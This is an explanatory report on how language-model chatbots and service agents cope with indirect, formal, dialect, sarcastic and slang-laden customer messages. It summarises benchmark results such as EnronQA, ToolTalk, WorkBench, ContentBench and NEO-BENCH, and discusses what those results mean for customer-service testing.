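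| Wording | EnronQA: correct answers | ToolTalk: successful conversations | WorkBench: correct tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 92.8% | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Direct | +0.3 | −2.0 | −2.6 |
| **Indirect** | −3.2* | −22.4* | −10.7* |
| **Formal** | −1.0 | −13.9* | −12.2* |
| **Casual** | −1.0 | −4.0 | −0.4 |
| Concise | 0.0 | −9.0* | +4.1 |
| **Verbose** | −3.0* | −4.7 | −1.9 |
| Calm | −0.5 | +1.3 | −1.9 |
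| **Emotionally charged** | +0.5 | −8.7 | −8.5* |
| Grammatical | 0.0 | −4.8 | −2.6 |
| **Non-grammatical** | −1.8 | −9.3* | −4.1 |
| **Indian English** | −3.9* | −14.7* | −1.9 |
| **Singapore English** | −2.6* | −8.7* | −7.0* |
| **Black South African English** | −2.7* | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| **Nigerian English** | −2.7* | −6.8 | −0.4 |

*Bold marks the wordings under test; the others are plain controls. An asterisk marks p < 0.05: a difference this large would arise less than 5% of the time if wording had no effect.*

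Casual wording had no significant effect on any of the three benchmarks, while formal wording lowered scores on both agent benchmarks. Only indirect requests and Singapore English significantly lowered scores on all three. These results contradict the idea that chatbots fail because customers write informally.

Points in different columns aren't comparable. A ToolTalk conversation can fail at any of several turns, and the model already failed almost half of the conversations before any rewriting. The 22.4-point loss on ToolTalk and the 3.2-point loss on EnronQA therefore don't show that agents are seven times as sensitive to indirect requests as question-answering systems.

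Chen and colleagues also made 42 comparisons. About two would carry an asterisk by chance, and 16 do, so wording clearly matters. But some of the asterisks are probably false alarms, because they did not correct for the number of comparisons. A strict correction would require p below about 0.0012. The indirect and formal results on ToolTalk meet that standard, and Indian English on EnronQA is borderline. The WorkBench results for indirect requests (p = 0.002), formal requests (0.003) and emotional ones (0.012) do not meet it. The emotional result is also weak because emotional wording slightly raised gpt-5.4-mini's ToolTalk score.

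The drop on indirect requests has the best support from other models. Indirect requests lowered ToolTalk success by 19.7 points for gpt-5.4-mini and 14.3 for Kimi-K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Chen and colleagues note that gpt-5.6-terra had the best original scores but also the largest losses. Its higher scores left more room to fall, and it still completed about 30% of the indirect conversations, compared with roughly 18% for gpt-5.4-mini and 25% for Kimi-K2.6. The dialect results varied much more across models. Black South African English did not lower gpt-5.6-terra's ToolTalk success, but it lowered gpt-5.4-mini's by 18.0 points.

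Only 64 of the 90 indirect rewrites of WorkBench tasks passed the checks. The rest failed mostly because hiding the instruction also tended to remove the name of the record to change. The paper still reports a result for all 90 tasks. If that result includes the rejected rewrites, part of the 10.7-point loss for indirect requests came from requests that no longer contained enough information to act on.

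### Why casual wording is easier than indirect wording

The casual rewrites still named the action. A message such as "can u refund the 2nd payment on 4471 pls" is sloppy, but it states what the customer wants. With an indirect request, such as the question PPTOD failed on, "How do you expect me to contact the driver?", the agent has to infer it.

Casual wording lowered gpt-5.6-terra's score on EnronQA by 3.2 points when the researchers switched the search component to BGE-M3, which compares numerical representations of meaning. ToolTalk has only 50 conversations, too few to rule out a loss of as much as 12.7 points. "Pls" and "lmk" are also old and common, so we can't assume that models would handle slang they have rarely or never seen as well.

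The effect of formal wording is harder to explain. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents do worse when the request is less explicit. They parsed the sentences and found that only about 5% of indirect rewrites on the two agent benchmarks kept the original request's main verb as the main verb. Formal rewrites also tended to move it into a subordinate clause, as in "I would be grateful if you could delete the email." But the verb's position can't be the whole explanation, because verbose rewrites of WorkBench tasks kept the main verb in place about as rarely as formal ones did (14% and 16%), yet lowered scores by only 1.9 points, compared with 12.2 for formal rewrites.

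The rewriting method may partly explain this. The published instructions for formal rewrites were written for questions about an email and recommend openings such as "Could you please confirm" and "I wanted to check". If the model also used these openings when rewriting requests for action, an agent could reasonably have treated some of them as requests for information. Nearly all the formal rewrites passed the intent check, so any such change in meaning must have been subtle. A company could easily test this by comparing "Could you please confirm the refund" with "Please refund the second payment", which are equally polite.

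Users often make requests indirectly. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, classified 2,000 English messages from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared publicly. The indirect share of requests rose from 34.3% in 2023 to 41.7% in 2025. This category is broader than the one in the email tests because it includes sentence fragments and pasted text with no instruction. Statements such as "I need this song translated", the closest match to the requests in those tests, made up about a fifth of all requests in 2025.

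Šekrst and Karlić also recorded whether users named the action they wanted. Among opening messages that set a task, the share that didn't name the action rose from about 32% to 45%. Politeness markers such as "please" became rarer. People may share their more unusual conversations, and the mix of users changed over those two years, so the trend may not hold for a bank's customers. But a test set of only explicit requests would probably leave out a large share of real ones.

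### When the search misses the right document

For each EnronQA question, Chen and colleagues recorded whether the right email was among the five that the system retrieved, so they could tell whether a wrong answer came from retrieval or a later step. They use "recall" to mean the share of questions for which the right email was retrieved.

Verbose questions mainly hurt keyword search. BM25, a standard keyword method, scores an email by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. The verbose rewrites added chatter about meetings, coffee and overflowing inboxes, so they also matched many irrelevant emails. Recall fell by 28.0 points and correct answers by 26.0. Among questions that BM25 had handled in their original form, recall fell as padding increased, from 95.7% in the least padded quarter to 44.6% in the most padded.

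SPLADE, a search model that learns how much weight to give each word, lost only 0.2 points of recall on the same verbose questions. The two methods had performed almost equally well on the original wording (92.8% and 93.5%), so a company that tested only structured queries would have had little reason to prefer either. It would have seen the difference if it had also tested messages like the one from the upset customer who tells the whole story before mentioning the double charge.

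*Out of Style* (2025), which used language models from 2024, also found that the search component was a weak point. It tested two neural search models, Contriever and the newer ModernBERT. Rewording the queries reduced recall by an average of 16.7% with Contriever and 13.3% with ModernBERT. The largest single drop was 40.4%, with Contriever on informal versions of real Bing queries. ModernBERT lost 15.6% on the same queries.

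This result may differ from the small effect of casual wording in the email tests because "informal" meant something different here. For example, the informal version of "Who is the author of Dolores Claiborne?" began "Hey, do you happen to know" and ended "I'm kinda curious!" Such rewrites added almost 14 tokens on average, whereas the casual email rewrites dropped unnecessary words. The extra words may therefore have caused some of the harm attributed to informality, although the researchers found no consistent link between length and lost recall across their rewrites.

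The size of the drop also depends on how replies are scored. With ModernBERT and Qwen2.5-72B, informal wording of the Bing queries lowered the score by 20.7% when a program looked for the exact answer in the reply, but by 4.1% when a language model judged the replies. The harshest rewrite, which translated each question into Afrikaans and back, still lowered the judge's score on those queries by 15.2%. But that rewrite also damaged some of the content rather than just changing the style. For example, it misspelled the name of the ship HMS Blankney as "HMS Blankey".

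A larger language model helped with only some rewrites. On one set of questions, hard-to-read wording lowered the score by 22.4% for a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters and by 16.3% for one with 72 billion, but the larger model handled back-translated questions no better. Adding a reranker, a second model that re-sorts the search results before the language model reads them, was more promising. It improved retrieval by 16.6% for rewritten questions and 7.4% for the originals, which narrowed the gap between them but did not close it.

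### When the model has the right document and still answers badly

Better search did not remove the losses from indirect questions or dialect in the email tests. With SPLADE, indirect questions lowered recall by 1.8 points and the share of correct answers by 3.2 points. The four dialects together lowered recall by 0.9 points and correct answers by 3.0 points. Some of the loss must therefore have occurred after the search, when the model read the question and the emails.

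Chen and colleagues examined every wrong answer gpt-5.6-terra gave when it had the right email, to the original questions and to the rewrites in ten styles. In 44 cases, the model had answered the original question correctly but got the rewrite wrong. Nineteen of these 44 wrong answers contained something the email did not support. In four, the model gave the wrong kind of answer, such as a name instead of a time, and in two it said the information was missing when it wasn't.

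The researchers take those last six cases, though few, as the clearest sign of misreading, because no such errors occurred among the other wrong answers. Another nine of the 44 were not really the model's errors, because the reference answer was faulty or the grading too strict. The losses on EnronQA were small, so such scoring problems could account for a noticeable part of them.

Rewording caused more errors on complex questions. Rewriting in one of the marked styles turned 1.6% of correct answers to simple questions into wrong ones, compared with 4.1% for messages that asked two or more things and 4.3% for questions that required at least three steps of reasoning. An upset customer who wants a refund, an explanation and to speak to a person is therefore likely to be harder to handle than a study of single-need messages would suggest.

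In 237 cases, the search did not give the model the right email. Although its instructions were to use only the emails it had received, the model gave a confident answer in 74% of these cases and reported that the information was missing in 23%.

### When the agent leaves out an action

In the ToolTalk conversations, gpt-5.6-terra did less when requests were worded indirectly or formally. The share of required calls it made fell by 11.3 percentage points with indirect wording and by 10.3 points with formal wording. Neither wording significantly changed its rate of incorrect actions.

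When WorkBench requests were worded formally, the share of tasks in which the agent made no tool calls rose from 0.4% to 12.2%. That increase is almost as large as the total drop in tasks completed correctly. It is also the study's strongest evidence that the agent skipped actions, because counting tasks with no calls doesn't depend on how strictly a grader compares names or dates.

With indirect requests, by contrast, the same agent nearly always called some tool, but its calls matched the expected ones less well, lowering its F1 score by 8.4 points. This score is a poor measure of harm, because casual wording lowered it by 14.8 points, more than any other style, yet the agent completed almost as many tasks as before. Agents can evidently reach the right result through unexpected calls, so a company that checks only whether the calls match a script could wrongly conclude that its agent fails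 casual customers.

Omissions are hard to notice because the reply can be fluent and entirely true. Suppose the shop's agent writes, "I'm sorry about this. I can see two payments for order 4471, and the second one is a duplicate." If the agent never called the refund tool, the customer still doesn't have the money. But both the customer and anyone who reads only the conversation may assume that the refund is on its way, so the customer has no reason to complain for several days. A wrong action, such as refunding another customer's order, leaves a record that someone can find.

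On WorkBench, formal wording reduced the share of tasks with unwanted changes from 8.9% to 4.8%. But an agent that does nothing makes no unwanted changes, so a company that tracked only those changes would have recorded an improvement while customers got less help. Counting completed actions separately from unwanted ones avoids this mistake.

Models often leave out required tool calls even when nobody rewords the request. *MultiCAT-Bench* tested ten models on 3,789 tool-use tasks and found a recall of about 72% and a precision of about 88%. At those rates, if a set of tasks required 100 calls, the models would miss about 28 of them and add about 10 wrong ones.

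### Ordinary paraphrases and strict graders

Some changes of wording have little effect on agents. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 199 single-message tasks. Most were open models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and one was OpenAI's o4-mini from 2025. Typing errors and paraphrases in the requests or tool descriptions lowered accuracy by less than 5 points on average for every model. Misleading tool names and descriptions lowered it by about 40 points, and temporary tool failures by about 30. For a company with a fixed testing budget, unreliable software may be a bigger risk than misspelled requests.

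This fits the email results better than it first appears, because a paraphrase normally keeps the request explicit. The direct and grammatical controls did much the same, and they made no significant difference on any of the three benchmarks. But the average combines changes to requests with changes to tool descriptions, and the margin of error was around 7 points for most models, so a moderate effect from either kind of change could go undetected.

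In an earlier study, *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025) found larger losses from paraphrasing but attributed most of them to the grading. They had a language model reword 200 requests without changing their meaning and gave them to nine models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini. Scores fell by between 8% and 19%. When a request about the humidity in "Miami,Florida" was reworded to say "Miami,FL", the agents looked up "Miami, FL". The benchmark marked these calls as wrong because it accepted "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and "FL", but not "Miami, FL". Mismatched values like this in tool calls accounted for 70% to 90% of the errors.

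A paired rewrite test therefore needs a grader that accepts every correct way of doing the task. Otherwise it measures how closely an agent copies the customer's spelling. A careless rewrite can also make the task impossible, as when some WorkBench rewrites lost the name of a record. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor reviewed 50 of their rewrites by hand and found no change of meaning.

### From an inbox to a service desk

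Nobody has run the same experiment with refunds, cancellations and real customers. An email assistant works for one person and searches that person's messages, while a service agent must follow company policy and may need to verify who is writing. Customers also combine styles that the experiment tested separately. The angry message about order 4471 is emotional, wordy and indirect in places, and the combined loss may not equal the sum of the losses from each style.

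In a real conversation, a service agent that doesn't understand an indirect request can also ask, "Would you like me to refund the second payment?" WorkBench gives no credit for such a question because it scores only the final state of the simulated office. Some of the tasks without a tool call may have ended with a sensible question like this.

However, before each turn, ToolTalk resets the conversation and the databases to what they would be if every earlier turn had gone right, so an agent's mistakes don't carry over. In a live chat, an agent that failed to find the duplicate payment on the first turn would have to handle the refund on the second turn without having found it.

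## Can language models recognise sarcasm, and do they answer it properly?

A sarcastic message can state the opposite of what the customer means. Good language models from 2025 recognised obvious written sarcasm almost every time. They did much worse on real forum posts and tweets, where human readers also disagree about what is sarcastic. Few studies test whether models answer sarcasm well, and a literature search in December 2026 found none that used real customer-service messages.

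### The cues that writing keeps and loses

Verbal irony is language whose intended meaning differs from its literal one. *iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) describes sarcasm as a form of irony that distances the speaker from an idea, often with contempt. The linguist who sorted the paper's examples labelled a remark sarcasm if it contradicted the facts and criticised the person it addressed, and irony if the criticism wasn't obvious. "Lovely service" is therefore sarcasm when a customer writes it to a courier who lost a parcel, and "lovely weather" is irony when someone says it in a downpour.

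Many sarcastic remarks don't fit the common definition of sarcasm as saying the opposite of what you mean. In *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, Jang and Frassinelli (2024) asked people how they would respond if a friend gave them a watering can and they had no plants. One wrote, "Maybe I will use it as an outside shower." The absurd suggestion shows that the present is useless, a meaning you wouldn't get by reversing the sentence.

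In the message "Great, third time this week my parcel was delivered to a neighbour", the clearest cue to sarcasm is the contrast between a word of praise and an event that most customers dislike. That it has happened three times makes the praise even less plausible. The reader also needs to know that people usually want parcels brought to their own door. Other writers signal sarcasm by exaggerating, with a "wow" or an "absolutely perfect".

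Speakers also signal sarcasm with their voice and face. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SarcasmReasoner*, give the example of someone saying "Oh, that's just great" in a flat voice while rolling their eyes. A transcript would include only the words, which read as praise.

Inoshita and Mizuno (2025), in *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents*, express the contrast as a formula. M is the attitude that the words express on their own, from −1 to 1, and E is how most people would judge the situation, on the same scale. A remark counts as sarcastic if

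sgn(M) ≠ sgn(E),

where sgn keeps only the sign and treats values within 0.05 of zero as neutral. Suppose that the parcel message has M = 0.7 and E = −0.6. The signs differ, so it is sarcastic. If the customer is out all day and asked the courier to use the neighbour, E might be 0.5, and "great" is sincere.

The rule is only a rough guide. "My parcel went to the neighbour again" is a plain complaint, but it might have M = 0 and E = −0.6, so the signs differ. Exaggeration, jokes and lies can also produce a mismatch, so Inoshita and Mizuno add a separate estimate of whether the speaker intends sarcasm. Their system also generates a likely situation for each sentence, because the datasets don't supply one. A courier's chatbot could look up the customer's delivery instructions instead.

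### What a literal reading does to the parcel message

Models that misunderstand irony mostly take it literally. *PILAPS* (2026) tested eight models in English and Chinese by having them choose between interpretations of a remark, and literal readings made up more than 84% of the errors on irony in both languages. This figure doesn't measure how often the models were wrong. The literal options tended to repeat the meaning of the words in the remark, which may have made them stand out, so models that write their own replies might make fewer such errors.

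Reading sarcasm literally can cause several errors at a service desk. Many companies score the sentiment of incoming messages to find unhappy customers. A scorer that relies on positive words would rate the parcel message as positive because it contains "great", so the customer would move down the queue and be counted as satisfied in the weekly report. An intent classifier might choose "delivery confirmed", since the message does report a delivery, and close the case. A model writing the reply might then produce "Glad to hear your parcel arrived! Is there anything else I can help with?"

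Recognising the sarcasm only identifies the message as a complaint. A good reply would also acknowledge that this has happened three times, check the delivery instructions, and offer to correct them or report the driver. It might also have to ask what the customer wants, because the customer hasn't mentioned a remedy.

A system could also handle this message without recognising the sarcasm. Everything after "Great" states the problem plainly, so an agent that checked why three parcels went next door would find out what was wrong.

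A tool-using agent might also carry out a sarcastic instruction. If the customer adds "Sure, just give him the next one too," the agent might save the neighbour's address as the preferred one. *Sarc7* (2025) warns of this risk but doesn't measure how often it happens. Asking the customer to confirm the change would prevent most of the harm.

### Why some benchmarks report 99% and others 75%

In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, Haman (2026) tested 59 inexpensive models on ContentBench, a set of 1,000 short posts about academic research. The models had to label each post as sincere praise, sincere criticism, sarcastic criticism, a question or a statement about procedure. Half of the posts were "hard sarcasm", which GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind early ChatGPT, had misread. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, both from 2025, labelled all 500 of these correctly, and GPT-5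 Mini labelled 99%.

That set contains only sarcastic posts, so a program that called everything sarcastic would also get 100% on it. The other 500 posts, 100 for each of the five labels, show that the leading models weren't doing this. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average F1 score of 99.2 out of 100 across those labels.

Inoshita and Mizuno's system, by contrast, averaged 75.0% on three older datasets, two of forum posts (IAC-V1 and IAC-V2) and one of tweets (SemEval-2018). It splits the task among separate copies of GPT-4.1-mini, also from 2025, and combines their scores with a small statistical model. GPT-4.1-mini alone averaged 73.1%, so the system added only 1.9 percentage points. Differences between the datasets probably explain most of the gap with ContentBench.

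GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the ContentBench posts. They were instructed to make the posts easy for people to interpret but hard for an ordinary classifier, and to create sarcasm by combining lavish praise with weak evidence. One post, for example, celebrates a teaching method that raised scores by 0.8 points out of 100. The post contains both the praise and the reason to doubt it, so the reader needs little outside context.

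Haman kept only posts that the strongest models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1) all labelled the same way, and then checked every label himself. The near-perfect scores therefore show that cheap models agree with expensive ones about clear cases, and Haman limits his conclusions to such cases.

The older datasets contain text that people wrote for their own reasons, but the labels are less certain. For IAC-V2, nine annotators judged each post after seeing the post it replied to, but the published dataset omits that earlier post. A model therefore has to reproduce their judgements without some of the evidence they used. The annotators agreed 80% of the time on the one part of the dataset with published agreement figures.

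The SemEval tweets have another weakness. The organisers combined hashtags such as #sarcasm and #irony with human labels, then published the tweets without the hashtags. Some people presumably add such a hashtag because the joke is unclear without it, so removing it may remove the only cue. Oprea and Magdy examined a similar collection, in which annotators judged tweets with the hashtags removed. The annotators labelled 58% of the tweets that originally had a sarcasm hashtag as not sarcastic.

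| Dataset | Texts | Who decided what was sarcastic | Example result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContentBench | Posts written by two language models | Three language models, unanimously, with a check by Haman | Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with 99.6% of labels |
| IAC-V2 | Posts from debate sites | Nine readers who saw the preceding post | GPT-4.1-mini was right on 76.8% |
| SemEval-2018 | Tweets | Hashtags and human annotators | GPT-4.1-mini was right on 69.9% |
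| iSarcasm | Tweets | The people who wrote them | Human readers had an F1 score of 61.6 |

Results on the same data can also vary a lot between papers. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RAM-SD*, report 80.7% on SemEval for a method called CAF-I, while Inoshita and Mizuno report 65.7%. Inoshita and Mizuno ran it on GPT-4.1-mini, and a different underlying model may explain some of the 15-point gap. Zhou and colleagues' own system reached 86.3% on SemEval with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. It looks up similar texts with known labels before deciding, which improved its score by about 5 points. The system may be learning how a dataset's annotators use the label as much as how to recognise sarcasm.

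Asking a model to reason step by step doesn't reliably help. In the same study, it lowered GPT-4o's average accuracy on four datasets from 68.7% to 59.4%. But Li and colleagues found that the reasoning version of Qwen3-Omni, an open model that also processes sound and video, did about 2 points better than the standard version on clips from English-language television.

The choice of model matters more. On the mixed half of ContentBench, the 59 models recognised an average of only 52% of the sarcastic posts, compared with at least 93% for every other label. Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, recognised 4% of the hard set. A company that uses a small model to save money or keep data in-house can't assume it has the abilities of the leading models.

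### What authors mean and what readers perceive

Most datasets record whether readers found a text sarcastic, but a chatbot has to respond to what the customer meant. To measure the difference, Oprea and Magdy asked Twitter users for one sarcastic and three sincere tweets of their own, with an explanation of the sarcasm and a plain version of the sarcastic tweet. Three other people then judged each tweet in a test set, and their majority vote set the reader's label.

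| | Readers: sarcastic | Readers: not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Author meant sarcasm | 61 | 26 |
| Author was sincere | 50 | 322 |

The readers missed 30% of the intended sarcasm (26 of 87), and 45% of the tweets they considered sarcastic were sincere (50 of 111). They were right about 83% of the tweets overall, but calling every tweet sincere would have been right 81% of the time. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure when sarcasm is rare. The best detection model tested, from 2018, had an F1 score of 36.4 on these tweets, compared with 87.4 on a dataset labelled by hashtag.

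The error rates in the table suggest how much label noise can limit a benchmark score. If readers made errors at these rates when labelling a dataset with equal numbers of sincere and sarcastic texts, a model that always identified the author's intent would match their labels on 70% of the sarcastic texts and 87% of the sincere ones, for a score of about 78%. The forum annotators had more context and probably made fewer errors, so this isn't an estimate of the ceiling for IAC-V2. But a score of 75% on such data doesn't necessarily mean that a model fails to recognise a quarter of all sarcasm.

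Sarcasm also differs between settings. Jang and Frassinelli trained three small language models on one dataset at a time and tested them on others, where most did poorly. The sarcasm in these datasets was aggressive in debate posts, often self-mocking in tweets, and mostly friendly teasing in television dialogue. A customer who is sarcastic to a courier wants something from the person they are mocking, which is rarely true of the people in these datasets.

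One of the iSarcasm tweets seems to address a company: "do all your driver's take a course on how to #tailgate!" Its author also wrote a plain version, which politely requests that the drivers be asked to stop tailgating. Such pairs would suit a paired rewrite test well, because the customer has confirmed that both messages mean the same thing. A company could collect them by asking customers who left sarcastic messages what they had wanted.

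Recent work on complaints relies on invented customers. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), a language model plays a dissatisfied customer with a set profile and communication style. Hu and colleagues commissioned rude booking conversations in 2022 that included a sarcastic customer, but the writers had no real grievance.

### Sarcasm in mixed languages

Many customers combine languages in one message. Majumder and Sen (2026), in *Small Wins Big*, tested whether four open models could recognise sarcasm in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Without examples, the models classified between 49.5% and 60.4% of the texts correctly, where guessing would give 50%. DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained for the task, reached 84%.

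This doesn't show that a small model understands sarcastic customers better. The texts were headlines from *The Onion*, a satirical publication, and the news site *HuffPost*, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had translated into Hinglish. Each headline's label depended on its source. DistilBERT was trained on nearly 19,000 English headlines labelled the same way, so it could learn each publication's style. The four general models had to infer that "sarcastic" meant roughly "from *The Onion*".

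The comparison between languages is more informative because it uses the same headlines and labels. All four models did worse in Hinglish than in English, by 7 points (Mistral and Gemma 3) to 17 points (Llama 3.1). Some of this drop must come from poor translations, since two reviewers found 15% of a sample unsatisfactory.

According to *The Register Gap* (2026), Nigerian speakers may signal sarcasm by switching from Standard English to Pidgin, a cue that English-only benchmarks cannot capture. A system that first translates everything into Standard English would lose that cue.

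### Can models answer what the speaker meant?

A correct label doesn't guarantee a suitable reply. In *Is the Pope Catholic?*, Yerukola, Vaduguru and colleagues (2024) tested replies using short stories in which one character uses irony, a metaphor, an indirect request or an evasive remark. A language model wrote the other character's reply. GPT-4 then judged whether that reply was closer to one that responds to the speaker's real meaning or one that responds to the literal meaning. Human judges agreed with GPT-4 about 77% of the time and with one another about 80% of the time.

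Five open models from 2023 gave suitable replies 50% to 55% of the time on average across the four kinds of language, where chance was 50%. The models generally did better when choosing the right meaning from a list. Mistral-7B-Instruct improved to 60% when it first had to state what the speaker meant, and to 75% when the researchers supplied both the meaning and the type of language.

These models are now far behind the best, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The method is also limited for customer service because it compares each reply with only two alternatives. A sensible question such as "Would you like the next parcel left somewhere else?" might be judged closer to either one.

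Newer evidence on replies comes from tests of voice models. Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *ParaS2S*, gave these models the same words in a sincere and a sarcastic tone. One example is "It looks like you've outdone yourself with these answers!" A model should answer the sincere version with thanks, and the sarcastic one with an apology and a question about what was missing. It can only tell the two apart by intonation. An automatic judge scored the content and tone of the replies from 1 to 5.

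| System | Score on sarcasm items |
|---|---|
| Transcribes the speech and ignores tone | 3.01 |
| GPT-4o audio preview | 2.96 |
| Gemini | 3.26 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 2.94 |
| Kimi-Audio | 2.67 |
| Kimi-Audio after training on tone | 4.54 |
| Text model that receives the correct tone as a label | 4.79 |

An average score of 3 is worse than it looks, because models often gave the same kind of reply to both versions, earning a 5 for one and a 1 for the other. Most of the voice models therefore did no better than a system that couldn't detect tone. Any automated phone line that converts speech to text before processing it has the same limitation, because the conversion removes the tone.

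The last row shows that a text model from 2025 could answer well once the sarcasm had been identified. This contrasts clearly with the 2024 results, though the tests differ and these scenarios were simple. Human judges scored similar replies slightly lower than the automatic judge did, at an average of 4.3. For such remarks, the main difficulty therefore seems to have been detecting the sarcasm. Extra training helped a great deal with that, but the training and test items were produced in much the same way, so the gain with real callers may be smaller.

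### When the praise is sincere

A system made more sensitive to sarcasm will also mistake some sincere messages for sarcasm. A customer who writes "Great, the neighbour took my parcel in again!" may be grateful, and would then be baffled by an apology for terrible service. If detected sarcasm also triggers a transfer to a human agent, the agent has to spend time on a customer who had no complaint.

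Sound can make this error more common. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hear What They Expect*, tested Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni on Mandarin and English speech. Giving the models audio as well as the words made them mistake more sincere remarks for sarcasm, without helping them catch more real sarcasm. Both models tended to treat raised pitch and irregular pauses as sarcastic, although these weren't the cues that marked sarcasm in either language. When the researchers altered only pitch and pauses, the models misread up to 60% of the sincere remarks as sarcastic. Such a system might misread callers as sarcastic when they are excited or pause to read out an order number.

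Li and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they trained a version of Qwen2.5-Omni to detect sarcasm in television clips. With their full method, the model caught more sarcasm than it did with simpler training, but it also mislabelled more sincere remarks as sarcastic. General models tend to make the opposite mistake in written tests. The 59 models in ContentBench recognised 94% of the sincere praise on average, so the weaker ones mostly erred by taking sarcasm at face value.

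When most messages are sincere, even a detector with a moderate false-alarm rate can be wrong more often than right when it flags sarcasm. Earlier studies cited by Jang and Frassinelli put the usual share of sarcasm at 8% to 12%. If 1,000 of 10,000 customer messages were sarcastic, a detector as good as the readers in the iSarcasm test would catch about 700 of them and wrongly flag about 1,200 sincere messages, so nearly two-thirds of its alarms would be false. The real share in customer service is unknown, and a detector with access to account records should do better than people reading isolated tweets.

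A test therefore needs both sarcastic and sincere messages. *(RSA)^2* (2025) places the same remark in two situations. In one example, Lara asks whether a dress fits, and Simon replies that it must have been made for her. The dress is far too long in one version and fits perfectly in the other. A courier company could do the same with "Great, you left it with the neighbour again," by setting up one test account with a request for delivery to the neighbour and another with an instruction not to deliver there. A system that always apologises would fail the first case, and one that always says thank you would fail the second.

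When the records don't show whether a message is sarcastic, the model can give a reply that suits a grateful customer and an annoyed one reasonably well, such as "I can see that your last three parcels went to your neighbour. Would you like to keep it that way or change it?" This isn't much of an apology, but it lets the annoyed customer fix the problem without having to explain the sarcasm.

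## What happens with slang and words newer than the model?

Good language models know most established English slang. In *How do Language Models Generate Slang*, Wu and Sun (2025) tested GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, on terms from an online slang dictionary. Given each term in a sentence, the model chose the right meaning from four options 98.9% of the time. New or newly popular words cause more trouble, although a model can often guess their meaning from the rest of the message.

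### What the model has to work with

A language model splits text into tokens from a list that its developers fixed before training, so it breaks a word that isn't on the list into smaller pieces. The model has learned associations for each token, which it adjusts based on the surrounding text. How much this adjustment helps depends on whether the slang is an old word with a new meaning, a new word, or a term that means something else in another community.

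A driver might write to a company that runs charging points for electric cars, "Someone iced bay 3 again." *NEO-BENCH* (Zheng, Ritter and Xu, 2024) gives "ice" as an example of an old word with a new meaning. It refers to petrol or diesel cars that take up charging spaces. The model knows the word, but mostly in connection with frozen water, so it has to infer the new meaning from the rest of the sentence. "Some van has iced bay 3 again" would be easier, because a van is more likely to block a bay than to freeze it. A chatbot that takes the word literally might report frozen equipment and send an engineer.

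With a new word, the model has to rely more on the pieces that make it up. "Doomscrolling" contains two useful pieces, but they aren't always enough, and one system in the NEO-BENCH tests translated it into Chinese as a kind of rolling doom. Words for new concepts tend to break into smaller pieces, which give less information about the meaning. With the tokeniser of LLaMA, an open model, the pieces averaged 2.4 characters for such words, 3.0 for blends like "doomscrolling", and 3.2 for existing words with new meanings.

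Models had more trouble with reused words than with the most fragmented ones. Zheng and colleagues inserted each new word into a passage and ranked it against 5,000 common words by how likely several open models rated the resulting text. Reused words ranked 266 places higher on average than the other new words, so they were less surprising to the models, and little signaled that their meaning was new. Yet the stronger models defined reused words correctly least often, and translations of them were also the worst.

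When a slang word means different things in different communities, the model may know both meanings and choose the wrong one. *Toward Informal Language Processing* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "blazing", which can mean excellent in American slang but expresses anger in Britain. To interpret the message "absolutely blazing", a clothes shop needs to know where the customer is from or what happened to the order.

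Sun and colleagues also tested whether models could spot slang in subtitles from 100 American and British films. GPT-4 scored an F1 of 84.4 out of 100 at detecting whether a sentence contained slang, about the same as a RoBERTa trained for the task (84.2). It scored lower than RoBERTa at identifying the slang word itself (64.1 against 71.4), partly because the GPT models often didn't follow the required output format. Most of the models detected British slang more often than American slang. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show that an average score can hide differences between groups of customers.

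### Why slang is harder to keep up with than product names

A model's training cutoff is the date of the latest text in its training data. Words coined afterwards are missing, and a word that caught on shortly before the cutoff may appear only a few times. NEO-BENCH contains 2,505 words and phrases that emerged between roughly 2020 and 2023. Models with later cutoffs did better on them, as did larger models.

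Zheng and colleagues took 100 sentences that each contained a new word and made a second version of each, replacing the new word with an ordinary one that also fitted. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three commercial translation services correctly translated 34% to 47% of the original sentences into Chinese, and 67% to 73% of the altered ones. Translation is a hard test, since Chinese may have no equivalent for the new word. But the training cutoff can't explain the whole gap, because the systems did worse even on new words from before 2020 than on ordinary words.

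Product names also change after the model's training cutoff, but a company knows when it launches a product and can add the name to its help pages, where retrieval will find it. New slang is harder to track because nobody announces it. A list of unfamiliar spellings will miss existing words with new meanings, such as "iced", and customers may have stopped using a term by the time someone notices it.

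NEO-BENCH gives some idea of how hard it is to find new words and meanings. The researchers filtered words from Reddit by how often people used them and searched for them, then checked the remaining 9,590 by hand. Only about one in ten was a real new word or meaning, including just 107 old words with new meanings.

A company can still collect terms from its own conversations and put a short glossary in the model's instructions. *From Utterances to Networks* (2026) uses this approach to study slang on Reddit. The model receives a message and the glossary of the community where it appeared, then identifies which listed words are used as slang. The researchers had to remove false detections in a separate step, so a model with a glossary may still misjudge whether a customer means "iced" literally.

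### How much does the surrounding text help?

The best recent figures are for Chinese. *CNeo-Bench* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 18 models could define 4,759 Chinese internet expressions without context and with extended reasoning switched off. The best model, Kimi-K2.5 (2026), got 67.7% right, and GPT-5.1 (2025) got 50.9%. Three native speakers who knew internet slang averaged 85.6% on a sample with a different mix of expressions. Adjusted to the full set's mix, their average would be about 83%.

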